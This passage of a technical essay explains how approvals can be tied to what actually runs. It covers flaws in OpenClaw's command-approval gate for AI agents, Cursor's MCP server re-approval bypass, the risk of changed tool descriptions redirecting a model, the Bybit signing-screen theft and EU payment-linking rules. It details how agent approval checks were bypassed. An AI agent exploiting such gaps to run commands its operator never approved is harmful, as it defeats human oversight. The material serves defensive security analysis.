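If environment variables have changed since the request, OpenClaw refuses the command instead of restoring the old values. This is probably because the record contains only a hash of them, as OSV's *GHSA-hjvp-qhm6-wrh2* describes, and the old values can't be recovered from a hash. The hash must also cover every variable that the executor will use. Until version 2026.4.2, the approval and the executor normalised the variables' names by different rules, so the approval could omit a variable that still reached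 the program. The fix aligned the approval's rules with the executor's, according to OSV's *GHSA-98ch-45wp-ch47* (2026).

The plan fixed the name "python3" but not the program it resolved to. GitLab's *GHSA-q399-23r3-hfx4* (2026) explains that a change in the PATH search after approval could make the node run a different program. Version 2026.3.1 prevents this by pinning the executable. Before launch, the current version of OpenClaw checks that the resolved path hasn't changed and, if the program's file is writable, that the hash of its contents hasn't either. If someone puts a new python3 in a directory earlier in PATH, OpenClaw refuses the run.

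### Snapshots of script files

Even with the right program in the right directory, report.py could change after the approval. OpenClaw therefore records a snapshot of the script and compares it with the file before execution. Finding the script in the command is difficult because each interpreter (the program that reads and runs a script) has its own options and its own place for the file name.

The maintainers' first fix, on 7 March 2026, used a list of interpreters they knew and covered shell scripts and a few others. A review the next day found that it missed scripts for Bun and Deno, two programs that run JavaScript, and the maintainers added them on 9 March, according to GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026). The completed fix in version 2026.3.8 still did not cover other script runners. If a command's runner was not on the list, OpenClaw took no snapshot and therefore skipped the final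 comparison, according to OSV's *GHSA-qc36-x95h-7j53* (2026).

OpenClaw version 2026.3.11 reversed the default and refuses to run an approved interpreter command unless it can identify exactly one local file to record, as GCVE's *GHSA-XF99-J42Q-5W5P* (2026) describes. A gap in the list should now block a legitimate command instead of letting an altered one through. This inconveniences operators who use commands such as package scripts, which may load several files. OpenClaw suggests running those in a sandbox (an isolated environment) or explicitly trusting them.

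Refusal works only if the software recognises that it doesn't understand a command. In version 2026.4.2, the maintainers fixed another way of running a local script through a package manager, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-41360* (2026). Ten days after the earlier advisory on environment variables, another advisory covered BusyBox and Toybox, single programs that each contain many smaller ones. Version 2026.4.12 treats them as opaque and refuses to approve unsafe uses, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-35590* (2026).

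A snapshot covers one file. If report.py loads a second file, the comparison won't detect changes to that file. There may also be a brief gap between the comparison and when the interpreter opens the script by name. OpenClaw could close that gap by running a private copy of the script, but a script that looks for other files next to itself might then fail.

OpenClaw had a similar race in a separate check that scanned scripts for mistakes before execution but did not control which script ran. The check confirmed that a path lay inside the agent's workspace, then looked up the path again to read the file. Since version 2026.4.10, it opens the file once and checks the opened file, according to GCVE's *GHSA-GJ9Q-8W99-MP8J* (2026). The maintainers rated the flaw low severity because the scan could reveal only fragments of another file.

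### A normalising step that changed the command

The flaw fixed in version 2026.3.2 came from OpenClaw's own protection. While preparing the plan, version 2026.3.1 replaced the first item in the argument list, the program's name, with the full path of the program it had found. This is harmless for most commands, since "/usr/bin/python3 report.py" does the same as "python3 report.py" if python3 is in /usr/bin.

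Changing the first word of a command to a program's path can change what runs if the command uses a wrapper, a program that starts another program, for example with a time limit or a changed setting. The first word of such a command names the wrapper, and a later word names the inner program. OpenClaw replaced the first word with the inner program's path but left the later words unchanged. The inner program then received its own name as an argument, where it had a different meaning. According to GCVE's *GHSA-H3RM-6X7G-882F* (2026), the node could then run a local script that the operator had never approved, while the approval still displayed the original command.

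The advisory lists only version 2026.3.1 as affected. That release was also the first to pin executables found through PATH, so fixing one gap probably opened the other.

The operator evaluated the original request *r*, but the node ran the rewritten one, *C*(*r*). The plan was already wrong when the gateway stored it, so nobody had to alter it after the approval. Immutability only ensured that the node received the wrong plan intact.

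The first section required a canonical form to be the same for two requests if and only if they mean the same thing. A procedure can meet that requirement and still change what the executor does. Suppose it writes every amount in cents, so that each payment has its own distinct form, but the bank's software expects euros. The payment of 4,800 euros becomes 480000, and the bank sends 480,000 euros. If the executor *E* is going to run the canonical form, the procedure therefore has to satisfy a further condition for every request it accepts:

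*E*(*C*(*r*), *s*) = *E*(*r*, *s*)

In words, running the canonical form must have the same effect as running the original. This depends on the particular executor, so nobody can verify it from the canonicalisation routine alone. An executor that hashes the canonical form but runs the original doesn't need this condition, but it has the problem of Faramesh's trailing space.

The advisory explains the cause of the flaw but not how the patch works. In the current documentation, the exact arguments and the pinned path of the executable are separate parts of the approval. This is a sound way to satisfy the condition. Unix supports it because the call that starts a program takes the file to run and the argument list as separate inputs, so the gate can pin the file without changing any word that the program will read. Even the first word, the name the program was started under, can matter. BusyBox,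 for example, uses it to decide which of its many commands to perform.

Tests can catch such errors if they compare effects as well as text. The maintainers had already moved in this direction with version 2026.2.23, which uses the same planned arguments for the policy check and the execution. OSV's *GHSA-796m-2973-wc5q* mentions tests that check whether the two agree.

OpenClaw sometimes showed the operator only the inner command, although the wrapper around it also ran. Version 2026.3.11 ties the approval to the exact arguments and shows the inner command only as a secondary preview, according to OSV's *GHSA-rw39-5899-8mxp* (2026). In June 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-53848* (2026) described the same mismatch in the allowlist, the list of commands that OpenClaw may run without asking. GitLab's *GHSA-2j8v-hwgc-x698* (2026) describes a flaw in which OpenClaw approved one argument list but built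 a different one for execution. NVD's *CVE-2026-53822* (2026) lists 2026.5.18 as the first fixed version.

It makes sense to look inside wrappers, because an operator who approves a command with a time limit cares about the command, and a rule that checks only the wrapper's name is useless. But the gate should use the inner command only to inform the decision. If it builds the executed command from its own interpretation of the wrapper, any mistake in that interpretation changes the request.

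### Text that the shell expands after the check

A shell is an especially difficult wrapper because it rewrites the text it receives. In the command "ls *.txt", the shell replaces "*.txt" with the names of matching files in the working directory before starting ls. It also replaces variables with their values and can insert one command's output into another. The program receives the result, which may contain more words than the original text.

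If the gate checks the text before expansion, it checks words that the program may never receive. If the gate expands the text at 10:00 and the shell expands it again at 10:02, a new file or a changed variable can produce a different result. No fixed argument list is equivalent to "ls *.txt" in every state, so canonicalising the command into one changes its meaning.

A gate can avoid the second expansion by expanding the command once and starting the program directly with the resulting list. It can also forbid expansion, as OpenClaw does for "safe bins", a short list of text filters that it may run without asking. GitLab's *GHSA-mhq8-78pj-5j79* (2026) describes a flaw in which the check approved such a command before expansion changed how the shell read it. The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2026.5.18.

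In the current version, the shell must treat the arguments of safe bins as literal text, so it doesn't expand an asterisk into file names. The default list has six programs, including head, which prints the first lines of its input, and wc, which counts words. They may read only the data that another program passes to them, not files. OpenClaw never admits awk, sed or jq to the list, because it can't verify from their arguments that they will read only that data.

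These restrictions suit a few simple filters, but agents also need ordinary shell commands. For those, OpenClaw ties the approval to the command's text and relies on the operator's judgement. An automatic reviewer can approve some commands in her place. If a command starts a shell that first loads start-up files, OpenClaw skips the reviewer and asks the operator, because the approval doesn't cover those files. She can't see their contents in the command either, so asking her makes her responsible for the risk without giving her more information than the reviewer had.

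### What OpenClaw does and does not promise

OpenClaw calls its approvals "guardrails for operator intent, not hostile multi-tenant isolation", meaning that they aren't designed to protect users of one installation from each other. It treats everyone with authenticated operator access as trusted, and recommends separate installations for people who don't trust one another. An approval also doesn't limit what a command may do once it starts, so an approved script can change any file that the machine's permissions allow.

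The maintainers describe the binding of scripts as best-effort and don't claim to model every way an interpreter can load code. There is also a documented gap for programs inside a shell command. The node doesn't record each program that the shell will start until the approved command arrives, so it can't detect that somebody replaced one while a remote operator was deciding.

In their advisory on working directories, however, the maintainers call approval integrity a security boundary for commands that an operator has reviewed. This is consistent with the word "guardrails" if the two statements concern different promises. The maintainers don't promise that OpenClaw will contain a hostile user, but they do promise that, within the stated limits, the command the operator reviewed is the one that runs. The flaws from February to May broke the second promise. Many installations don't rely on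 it, because OpenClaw by default runs commands on the gateway or a node without asking for approval.

Permanent approvals need tighter limits than single ones because the gap between check and use lasts as long as the approval is valid. When an operator chooses "always allow" for an ordinary command, OpenClaw ties the permission to the exact arguments and the working directory. Approvals from before version 2026.8.1 lacked the directory, and upgrading deactivates them. For scheduled jobs, the permission also ends if somebody changes the job's definition, even if the change is later reversed. Commands that run a changeable script require a new decision each time.

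According to the documentation, once OpenClaw has committed a permission for one run of a scheduled job, the operator may revoke it too late to stop that run. This is hard to avoid unless the revocation and the launch share a lock.

OpenClaw also handles policy changes differently from Faramesh, which ties each approval to a policy version. Before OpenClaw's Mac app runs a command, it evaluates the command again under the current policy, inside a locked database transaction. If the operator has changed an unrelated rule since the approval, the command still runs, whereas Faramesh would refuse it and require a new decision. OpenClaw's method is more convenient, and it is just as safe when the decision depends only on the policy. But a person who approved the command under the old rules might have decided differently under the new ones.

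### Cursor's approval of a tool server

Cursor, an AI code editor, can connect to tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI programs use outside tools. A configuration file lists the servers, and an entry can give a server's name and the command that starts it. Programmers often keep this file in the project's shared repository, where colleagues can edit it.

Cursor asked the user to approve a server only once. In versions up to 1.2.4, anyone who could edit the configuration file could then replace the approved server's command, and Cursor would run the new one without asking again. The security company Tenable explains that Cursor had attached the approval to the server's name rather than to the contents of its entry. Cursor published the vulnerability in August 2025, and MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals*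 (2025) records it as CVE-2025-54136. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) credits Check Point Research with the discovery.

The window between check and use could last for months, because the user approved a server once and Cursor started it many times. Shortening that window would not have helped. According to SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-54136*, Cursor 1.3 requires new approval when the configuration's contents change.

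An editor can implement this by storing a digest of each approved entry in canonical form and recomputing it before every start. The digest should cover everything that affects what starts, including the command, its arguments, its environment variables and any network address. Canonicalisation prevents a new prompt when somebody only reorders the fields, which matters because people who see many pointless prompts may stop reading them. The editor also has to start the server from the parsed entry it hashed, without reading the file again.

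Such a digest covers the command but not the program it starts. If the entry names a script in the repository, a colleague can edit the script without changing the entry. If it names a software package without a version, the next start may fetch a newer release. OpenClaw's snapshots address the first case for shell commands. A configuration can avoid the second by specifying an exact version and the package's digest.

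OpenClaw can store permanent permissions that identify MCP tools by name. Each covers one agent, one configured server name and one tool name, with any arguments. The documented fields include no digest of the server's configuration or the tool's description. Cursor's old rule was similar, but the two products differ in who controls the name. A name is an adequate reference if only trusted people can change what it refers to. Cursor's file could come from a shared repository, whereas OpenClaw treats anyone who can change the gateway's configuration as a trusted operator.

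The phrase "with any arguments" matters more for the company in the payment example, because a permanent permission for a payment tool would cover a payment of 48,000 euros as well as one of 4,800. Revoking the permission may not take effect immediately, because OpenClaw loads these permissions when it prepares a session and doesn't reload them before each call.

### Pinning tool descriptions

When an agent connects to an MCP server, the server sends a list of its tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema for its arguments. The model uses the description to decide when and how to use the tool, so new text in it can redirect the model just as a hidden instruction in a PDF can. The server can send a different list at the next connection even if the configuration file and the command that starts the server haven't changed.

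Pinning applies the approach from Faramesh to this list. When the user approves a tool, the client, the program that connects to the server, computes

*d* = *H*(*C*(server, name, description, schema))

and stores *d* together with the approved text. At each later connection, it computes the digest of what the server now sends. If the result differs from *d*, the client withholds the tool and shows the user what has changed. It treats a tool without a stored digest as new.

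The schema has to be included because it can contain descriptions of arguments, which the model also reads. Including the server's identity prevents a different server from using the approval by copying the tool's text. The client should also give the model the stored text, so the model reads exactly what the user approved. Pinning is inconvenient when a server legitimately changes its descriptions, since even a corrected spelling mistake triggers a new request for approval.

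A digest of a tool's description covers only the text the server's owner wrote, not the code that runs. Suppose the company uses a remote tool that returns a supplier's account number. The owner, or an intruder on the server, changes the code so that it returns a stranger's account for Marlow Paper. The description hasn't changed, so the client finds that its digest still matches the approved one. If the payment gate uses this tool to resolve names before it evaluates a request, it writes the stranger's account into the canonical form and signs that form, and every later check of the signature succeeds.

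If a server runs on the user's own machine, the client can also pin its program by digest, as OpenClaw does with scripts. The client can't pin a remote server's program because it never receives the code, so the user has to trust the server's owner or check the results. For example, before paying Marlow Paper, the company could compare the account number with its own supplier list, which the server's owner can't change.

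## The Bybit theft: valid signatures on a transaction the signers did not see

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about 1.5 billion dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Bybit's authorised signers had approved the transaction that made the theft possible. Unlike OpenClaw's early approval records, which left out parts of the command, their signatures covered every field of the transaction, and the network carried out exactly what they had signed. The signers believed they were approving a routine transfer because their screens showed one.

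### Date, amount and attribution

The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) puts the loss at about $1.5 billion and dates the theft to "on or about" 21 February. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) gives the same date and a loss of more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 ether, the currency of the Ethereum network.

The FBI attributes the theft to North Korea and calls the operation TraderTraitor. In its notice, it lists addresses that held the stolen money but doesn't explain how it identified the thieves. Rivas and colleagues credit a researcher known as ZachXBT with tracing the money and linking it to Lazarus, a North Korean state hacking group.

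Investigators took several days to learn how the thieves had got in. On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) suggested that they had compromised several signers' computers. By 26 February, an interim report by the security company Sygnia pointed to a developer's machine at Safe, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). Safe makes Safe{Wallet}, the web application in which Bybit's signers reviewed transactions. DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* quotes Sygnia as finding no compromise of Bybit's own infrastructure. On 28 February, the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) published a statement in which Safe's team confirmed that the machine had been compromised and described the result as a "disguised malicious transaction".

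Trail of Bits was wrong about which computers were compromised but right about the kind of attack, in which attackers show people one transaction and get them to sign another. It had seen the same pattern in the thefts of $230 million from the exchange WazirX in July 2024 and $50 million from Radiant Capital that October.

### What each signer signs

Bybit kept the money in a smart contract, a program stored on the Ethereum network. The contract acted only on requests with valid signatures from at least three authorised people. A signer for such a contract typically keeps their private key in a hardware wallet, a small device with its own screen that signs data without revealing the key.

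The signers sign the digest of a structured message rather than an ordinary Ethereum transaction, and the contract later checks that digest. *EIP 712* (Bloemen, Logvinov and Evans) defines how to compute the digest. Like any canonical form, its encoding must give different messages different bytes.

Ethereum had once failed this requirement. It encoded transactions by one rule and left arbitrary byte strings as they were, so a byte string could be identical to an encoded transaction. A signature on the string was then also valid for the transaction. EIP-712 starts every structured message with two fixed bytes that no encoded transaction can start with. The digest is

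*d* = *K*(0x1901 ‖ *D* ‖ *M*)

Here *K* is Ethereum's usual hash function, Keccak-256; 0x1901 is the two fixed bytes; and ‖ joins byte strings. *D* is a digest of the domain, the setting in which the signature is valid. In version 1.4.1 of Safe's contract, the domain consists of the network's number and the wallet's address, according to Espresso Systems' *safe_tx_hashes*. A signature for one wallet is therefore invalid for another.

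*M* is the digest of the message itself:

*M* = *K*(*T* ‖ *e*₁ ‖ … ‖ *e*₁₀)

*T* is a digest of the fields' names and types, and *e*₁ to *e*₁₀ are the values of the ten fields, each encoded in 32 bytes. Alirun lists the fields in *How to verify your Ledger signature of Gnosis Safe transaction*. Five of them govern fees. The table compares the other five in an ordinary transfer of ether and in the transaction Bybit's signers signed, based on the analysis by Rivas and colleagues.

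| Field | Ordinary transfer | What the signers signed |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The receiving wallet | A contract written by the attackers |
| Value | The amount of ether | 0 |
| Call data | Empty | An instruction that looked like a transfer of zero tokens |
| Operation | 0 (call) | 1 (delegate call) |
| Nonce | The wallet's next number | The wallet's next number |

Call data is an instruction to the receiving contract. It can be any length, so the message contains its digest instead. Safe adds the nonce because EIP-712 does not protect against replays and leaves it to each application to reject a signed message that arrives twice.

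### A binding that held

The contract verified the signatures against all ten fields and then did what the fields specified. If the attackers had changed a single digit in those fields after the signers approved, the signatures would have failed verification.

The theft depended on the transaction's operation field, which specified a delegate call instead of an ordinary call. In an ordinary call, a wallet sends an instruction to another contract, which works on its own data. In a delegate call, the wallet runs the other contract's code on the wallet's data. A Safe wallet's data includes the address of the program that controls it. The attackers' code had a function called "transfer" that moved no money but replaced that address with one of theirs. From then on the wallet ran their program, and they could empty the wallet without any signatures from Bybit.

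The nonce worked too, but the attackers needed the signatures only once.

In the notation of the first section, let *r* be the transfer on the screen and *r′* the transaction in the table. The signers evaluated *r* but signed the digest of *r′*, and the contract executed *r′*. Every protection from the signature onwards worked correctly, but was applied to *r′* instead of *r*.

### Between the screen and the signature

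In Safe{Wallet}, one signer normally proposes a transaction and signs it. Safe's service stores the proposal and shows it to the other signers, who add their signatures. Anyone can then send the signed transaction to the network.

The attackers had altered the code that Safe's website sent to its users' browsers. For most people the site worked as usual. When one of Bybit's signers was about to approve a transfer from the targeted wallet, the code replaced the transaction just before signing. It then restored the original details, so the next signer saw the same routine transfer and also signed the replacement. Once they had enough signatures, the attackers sent the transaction to the network themselves.

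Requiring three signatures protects a wallet well against one stolen key or one dishonest employee. It gave little protection here because all the signers used the same web application. If three people each had an independent one-in-two chance of noticing a false transaction, all three would miss it one time in eight. When the same false screen deceives all of them, they may be almost as likely to miss it as one person would be. Dean and Hu's file checks failed in a similar way, because one attacker could influence every round.

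Safe's service could have detected the replacement. If Rivas and colleagues have reconstructed the attack correctly, the service received the details of a routine transfer with a signature that didn't match them, and stored both. Safe has since added a check that the digest and signature match the proposal, and Rivas and colleagues confirmed that the live service now rejects a mismatch. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation had reported that outside researchers found no vulnerability in the contracts or in the source code of the website and services. That assessment is fair for the contracts but too favorable for the service, which stored signatures without checking that they matched the proposed transactions.

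The new check would have stopped this attack but not a slightly different one. The attackers controlled the page, so they could have stored the malicious transaction with its matching signature and shown the signers a routine transaction. Rivas and colleagues also suggest pinning the site's code, so that a browser refuses a script whose digest has changed. They note that this works only if the attackers can't also alter the page that loads the script.

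AI coding assistants can have the same gap between what the user approves on screen and what the software does. In July 2026, The Hacker News reported that approval boxes in some of them showed a link instead of the file it pointed to. Three of six vendors had fixed this, while Anthropic held that a developer who had trusted the folder and approved the edit was responsible.

### Why the device's display did not help

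A hardware wallet receives the bytes it is about to sign, so a compromised web page can't make it display a different transaction. Trail of Bits recommends keeping signing equipment off the network. That protects the keys, but Bybit's attackers didn't need to steal any. To stop the theft, the signers had to recognise from the device that something was wrong.

Some devices show only a digest of the transaction. A Keccak-256 digest is a string of 64 hexadecimal digits, and a signer can't tell the digest of a theft from that of a routine transfer by looking at it. The signer needs a second digest to compare it with. If that one comes from the web page, the attackers can make the page show the digest of the malicious transaction, and the two will match because the page and the device have the same bytes, which is all a match proves.

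The comparison could also be laborious. According to one of Safe's help pages, a Ledger, a common hardware wallet, hashed the Safe digest again and displayed the result, so the user had to copy the original digest into an online hashing tool to check it. People who approve transfers regularly are unlikely to do this each time.

Other devices, such as the Trezor Model T, can display the fields of an EIP-712 message. Rivas and colleagues compared the original and malicious transactions in MetaMask, a browser wallet that also displays these fields, and found the differences easy to miss. The call data appeared as a long string of code, because EIP-712 doesn't specify how to interpret an instruction nested inside a field. The main clue was the operation, which had changed from 0 to 1, the value for a delegate call. But Bybit had signed a legitimate delegate call five weeks earlier, on 14 January,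 to transfer a token called mETH. The malicious call data also imitated a token transfer, so even a signer who noticed the 1 might have taken the transaction for a similar transfer.

Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the device. Rivas and colleagues agree, but add that designers should expect people to sign what they can't read. This seems right. A value of 0, if the device displayed it, could have alarmed a signer who expected to send ether, but a safeguard for over a billion dollars should not depend on someone noticing one digit.

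### Recomputing the digest on another machine

The signer can compute the second digest on a separate computer instead of taking it from the page. *Safe Multisig Transaction Hashes*, by pcaversaccio, provides a script for this. The user enters the network, the wallet's address and the transaction's nonce. The script fetches the proposal from Safe's service, prints every field and computes *D*, *M* and *d*. The signer then compares these values with the Ledger's display.

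Whether this would have exposed the attack depends on what Safe's service had stored:

- If it had stored the routine transfer, as Rivas and colleagues believe, the script would have computed that transfer's digest. The device would have shown the malicious transaction's digest, and the signer would have seen that they differed.
- If it had stored the malicious transaction, the digests would have matched. The script would still have printed the real fields, along with a warning about an untrusted delegate call, so the signer would have had to read the output as well as compare the digests.

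The first signer can't use the script in this way, because the service has no record of a transaction until somebody proposes it. The script therefore also lets the user type in the transaction's fields. pcaversaccio warns that the script fills any blank field with the value from Safe's service, or with zero if there is none, so a user who leaves fields blank may still be relying on the service.

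Lido DAO's *Safe Tx Hash Verifier for Mitigating UI Spoofing Risk* states a stricter version of the principle, that signers should derive the digest from the true, intended transaction. Lido DAO, which puts the Bybit loss at 1.46 billion dollars, built a verifier that works entirely offline. OpenZeppelin's *Safe Hash Preview*, a similar tool made in response to the WazirX, Radiant and Bybit thefts, uses manual input by default.

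The second machine also has to be independent, because if the signer runs the script on an infected laptop, the attackers can falsify its output too. pcaversaccio recommends a dedicated computer with a secure operating system, which the signer turns on only to verify and sign transactions.

The signer also has to compare the whole digest. Many people would check only the first four and last four characters. An attacker who can vary an unimportant field, such as a fee setting, needs about 16⁸ attempts, or 4.3 billion, to find a malicious transaction whose digest matches the expected one in those eight places. An ordinary computer can do that, but matching all 64 characters is infeasible. Comparing only *D* is no use, because it is the same for every transaction from the same wallet.

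A matching hash does not show that a transaction should be signed. *Secure multisig safe verification*, a guide for signers, warns that a match confirms only which transaction somebody proposed, so the signer must also review the call data. *Multisig SOP*, a written procedure for shared wallets, asks signers to confirm the transaction with a coordinator over a trusted channel, decode the call data, simulate the result and then compare digests. Tenderly's *Transaction Hash Verification for Safe Simulations* (2025) combines the last two steps by showing the digests next to a simulation. However, the user starts that simulation from the Safe application, so its input still comes from the application compromised in February.

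A careful signer can use these tools to reliably detect a substitution. They also add several steps to each approval, and the wallet's contract cannot check whether the signer completed them.

### Descriptions that a device can display

Readable signing formats are meant to show signers the amount and the payee, as European law already requires for many online bank payments. The Ethereum Foundation launched one such format, Clear Signing, on 12 May 2026. Four Pillars describes it as a structural attempt to solve the problem of signing unreadable data.

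Unchained's *Ethereum Foundation Launches Clear Signing Standard to End Blind Signing Exploits* describes the standard's two parts. ERC-7730 defines a file that describes in words what a contract's instructions do. ERC-8176 lets independent reviewers vouch for the file's accuracy. Anyone can submit a description to a shared registry, and each wallet has its own set of trusted reviewers. A device could then display "Send 100 tokens to" and an address instead of a string of code.

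Ledger's *Clear Signing* stresses that the description never modifies the transaction. The device signs the same bytes as before, which avoids OpenClaw's mistake of rewriting a command to protect it. But the description can be wrong. If it calls an instruction a transfer and the contract does something else, the signer again approves one thing and signs another. An instruction's name doesn't determine what it does. Bloemen and colleagues had pointed out that "transfer", with the same input types, sends an amount in one kind of token contract and a particular numbered item in another. The attackers' contract used the same name for an instruction that gave them control of the wallet.

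Clear Signing might have prevented the Bybit theft, depending on how the device treated a contract that no trusted reviewer had described. If the device had refused to sign or displayed a prominent warning, the signers would probably have stopped. If it had fallen back to raw data, and they were used to seeing that, they might still have approved the transaction. The description also has to cover the instruction nested inside the Safe message, which EIP-712 alone does not make readable.

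The evidence of adoption in 2026 is mostly announcements. Coinspeaker's *Ethereum-Community beendet blindes Signieren* lists Ledger, Trezor, MetaMask, WalletConnect and Fireblocks among the early supporters, and reports that Trezor planned to add the standard before 30 June. According to Coin Insider's *Ethereum Foundation Launches “Clear Signing” Standard to Replace Unreadable Transaction Approvals*, there is no mandatory timeline for adoption. Four Pillars lists coverage and the incentive to adopt among the open questions. Wallets will often fall back to raw data until most of the contracts people use have descriptions, and wallet makers can't achieve that alone.

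### Limits on what the wallet may do

A wallet can also block dangerous transactions even if its signers approve them. To stop the Bybit theft, it would have had to restrict the type of operation. A limit on the amount, like the 5,000 euros in the payment example, would not have helped, because the transaction had a value of 0 and was disguised as a transfer of zero tokens.

Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler contract that can only send ether and tokens. Because it could not make delegate calls, it could not have run the attackers' transaction even with valid signatures from everyone, and a device could have displayed its few operations in readable form. However, Bybit's January transfer of mETH used a delegate call, so the company would have needed another way to make such transfers. A less drastic rule allows delegate calls only to contracts on a fixed list. pcaversaccio's script has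 such a list but only warns the signer, whereas a rule in the contract would block the transaction.

Rivas and colleagues also propose an internal service that checks transactions against a company's policies. The attackers sent the signed transaction to the network themselves, so a check on Bybit's own submissions would not have covered it. To block such a transaction, the service needs its own key, and the contract must require that key's signature along with the human signers'. The service must also check the exact message it signs and get that message from somewhere other than the signers' web page. A participant in a Safe forum thread, *Seriously, what is the strategy here?*, mentions several teams that are building such co-signers for Safe wallets.

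A monitor without a signing key could still raise an alarm. Signatures sent to Safe's service are public, so the monitor can recompute each proposal's digest and check the signatures against it. If Rivas and colleagues are right about what Safe's service stored, the first signature on 21 February failed that check before the other signers approved.

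## Payment approvals tied to amount and payee: European law and agent mandates

For many online payments, European law requires the bank to show the payer the amount and the payee, and to tie the payer's approval to both. This rule, known as dynamic linking, is Article 5 of Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389. Payers give their approval through strong customer authentication, which means proving who they are with at least two of three kinds of evidence: something they know (a PIN), something they have (a phone) and something they are (a fingerprint).

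### One payment under Article 5

Article 5 has four requirements. The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code that results from the payer's approval must be specific to both. The bank may accept the code only for the amount and payee that the payer agreed to, and any change to either must invalidate it.

The regulation prescribes no technology. Its fourth recital, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures among the options. Suppose the bank uses a keyed code, with a secret key *k* that only the bank and the bookkeeper's phone app hold:

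*c* = MAC*ₖ*(amount ‖ payee ‖ *n*)

MAC is the function that computes the keyed code, and *n* is a nonce that the bank issues for this payment. The payment to Marlow Paper then goes as follows:

1. The bookkeeper enters 4,800 euros and the supplier's account number on the bank's website.
2. The bank sends these details and *n* to her phone, and the app displays the amount and the payee.
3. She approves with her fingerprint. The app computes *c* from the details it displayed and sends it to the bank.
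4. The bank computes the code again from the payment it is about to make and compares the two.
5. If they match and *n* is unused, the bank marks *n* as used and sends the money.

If an intruder changes the stored amount to 48,000 or changes the account number after step 3, the bank computes a different code and refuses the payment at step 4. Marking *n* as used prevents a replay. Twilio's *Understanding Dynamic Linking in PSD2* lists single use among the requirements for the code.

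But if malware in her browser changes the amount during step 1, the phone displays 48,000, and only the bookkeeper can stop the payment. If she approves without reading, the code is valid for 48,000 and step 4 succeeds. Dynamic linking therefore depends on an accurate display as much as on the code, and Article 5 requires banks to protect the integrity of the displayed information as well as the amount and payee. The Safe transaction digest covered more fields than Article 5 requires, but the screens at Bybit had no such protection.

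### What the code may leave out

The code need not cover the invoice number, the execution date or the goods. If an intruder changes the invoice number after the approval, the code stays valid, so Marlow Paper gets its money but may credit it to the wrong invoice. A changed date could make the payment fail if the account is empty that day. In an online shop, the code doesn't show what the payer thought they were buying. A bank may make the code cover more fields, since Article 5 sets only a minimum.

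The minimum is lower for a batch of payments, where the code must be specific to the total and the payees. Suppose the bookkeeper approves 4,800 euros for Marlow Paper and 200 for a courier. If somebody swaps the two amounts, the total and the payees stay the same, so a code that meets only the article's minimum is still valid. A digest of the whole list would detect the swap. The European Banking Authority records a question whose submitter worried about how to link a batch that might contain thousands of account numbers. Computing a digest of such a file is easy, but getting a person to check the payments is harder, because nobody will read thousands of payees on a phone.

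Another question, the EBA's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking*, asks whether the code may cover just a meaningful part of the payee's identifier. This is a security risk. If the code covered only the last four digits of an account number, about one account in 10,000 would match, and a criminal with access to many accounts might have one of them.

A complete account number can also be wrong. If someone has edited the supplier list before step 1, the phone displays "Marlow Paper" above a stranger's account number, and the bookkeeper approves it. The code is then correctly tied to the stranger's account. Comparing the payee's name with the account holder's name can catch this. Banks in the euro area have had to offer this check on euro transfers since October 2025, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026).

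### The next European regulation

The Payment Services Regulation (PSR), part of the package that will replace the current payments directive, extends the name check to all credit transfers. In late 2026 it is close to adoption but not yet law. The Council of the EU adopted its position on 29 October, as Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) reports. The European Parliament's economic committee has since backed the text by 45 votes to two, and the full Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December. Parliament can still reject or amend the text, but only by an absolute majority of its members.

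Most of the regulation applies 21 months after it enters into force, and the wider name check applies after 27 months. If the EU publishes the regulation in early 2027, The Paypers expects the main fraud rules to apply between November 2028 and January 2029. Article 5 will therefore probably govern payments for about two more years.

The PSR also covers payments that the payer approved while being deceived. If a fraudster poses as a consumer's bank, the bank must refund the full amount, provided the consumer promptly notifies the bank and reports the fraud to the police. Investment and romance scams don't qualify. No authentication code can detect this kind of fraud, because the payer sees and approves the real amount and payee. The law can only assign the loss.

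### A mandate for one exact basket

Dynamic linking relies on a person looking at each payment. The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, also covers purchases that an AI agent makes while its user is away. Google launched it in September 2025 with three signed documents, the intent, cart and payment mandates (PYMNTS, *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*). The current version, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, instead has a checkout mandate, which authorises a purchase, and a payment mandate, which authorises paying for it. Each can be closed, covering one exact transaction, or open, setting limits for a later one. Working groups of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, are continuing the work.

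| Document | Main contents | Signer, user present | Signer, user absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | The items, prices and terms | Merchant | Merchant |
| Open checkout mandate | Permitted merchants and items, and the agent's public key | Not used | User |
| Open payment mandate | Limits on amount, payee and payment method, and the agent's public key | Not used | User |
| Closed checkout mandate | The merchant's signed checkout and its digest | User | Agent |
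| Closed payment mandate | The payee, amount, payment method and the digest of the checkout | User | Agent |

The user signs on a "trusted surface", a screen that deterministic code controls without a language model. The signing key may belong to the user or to the company that provides the agent. If it belongs to the company, the merchant and the payment companies have to trust the company's claim that the user consented.

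Suppose the agent orders 200 boxes of paper from Marlow Paper's online shop at 24 euros each, and the bookkeeper is present. The shop signs a checkout *J* that lists the boxes and the total of 4,800 euros. The trusted surface shows her the purchase, and she signs two closed mandates, one for the checkout and one for the payment, that both contain the digest *h* = *H*(*J*). The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, the company that holds her payment details, and receives a payment token. It then sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop.

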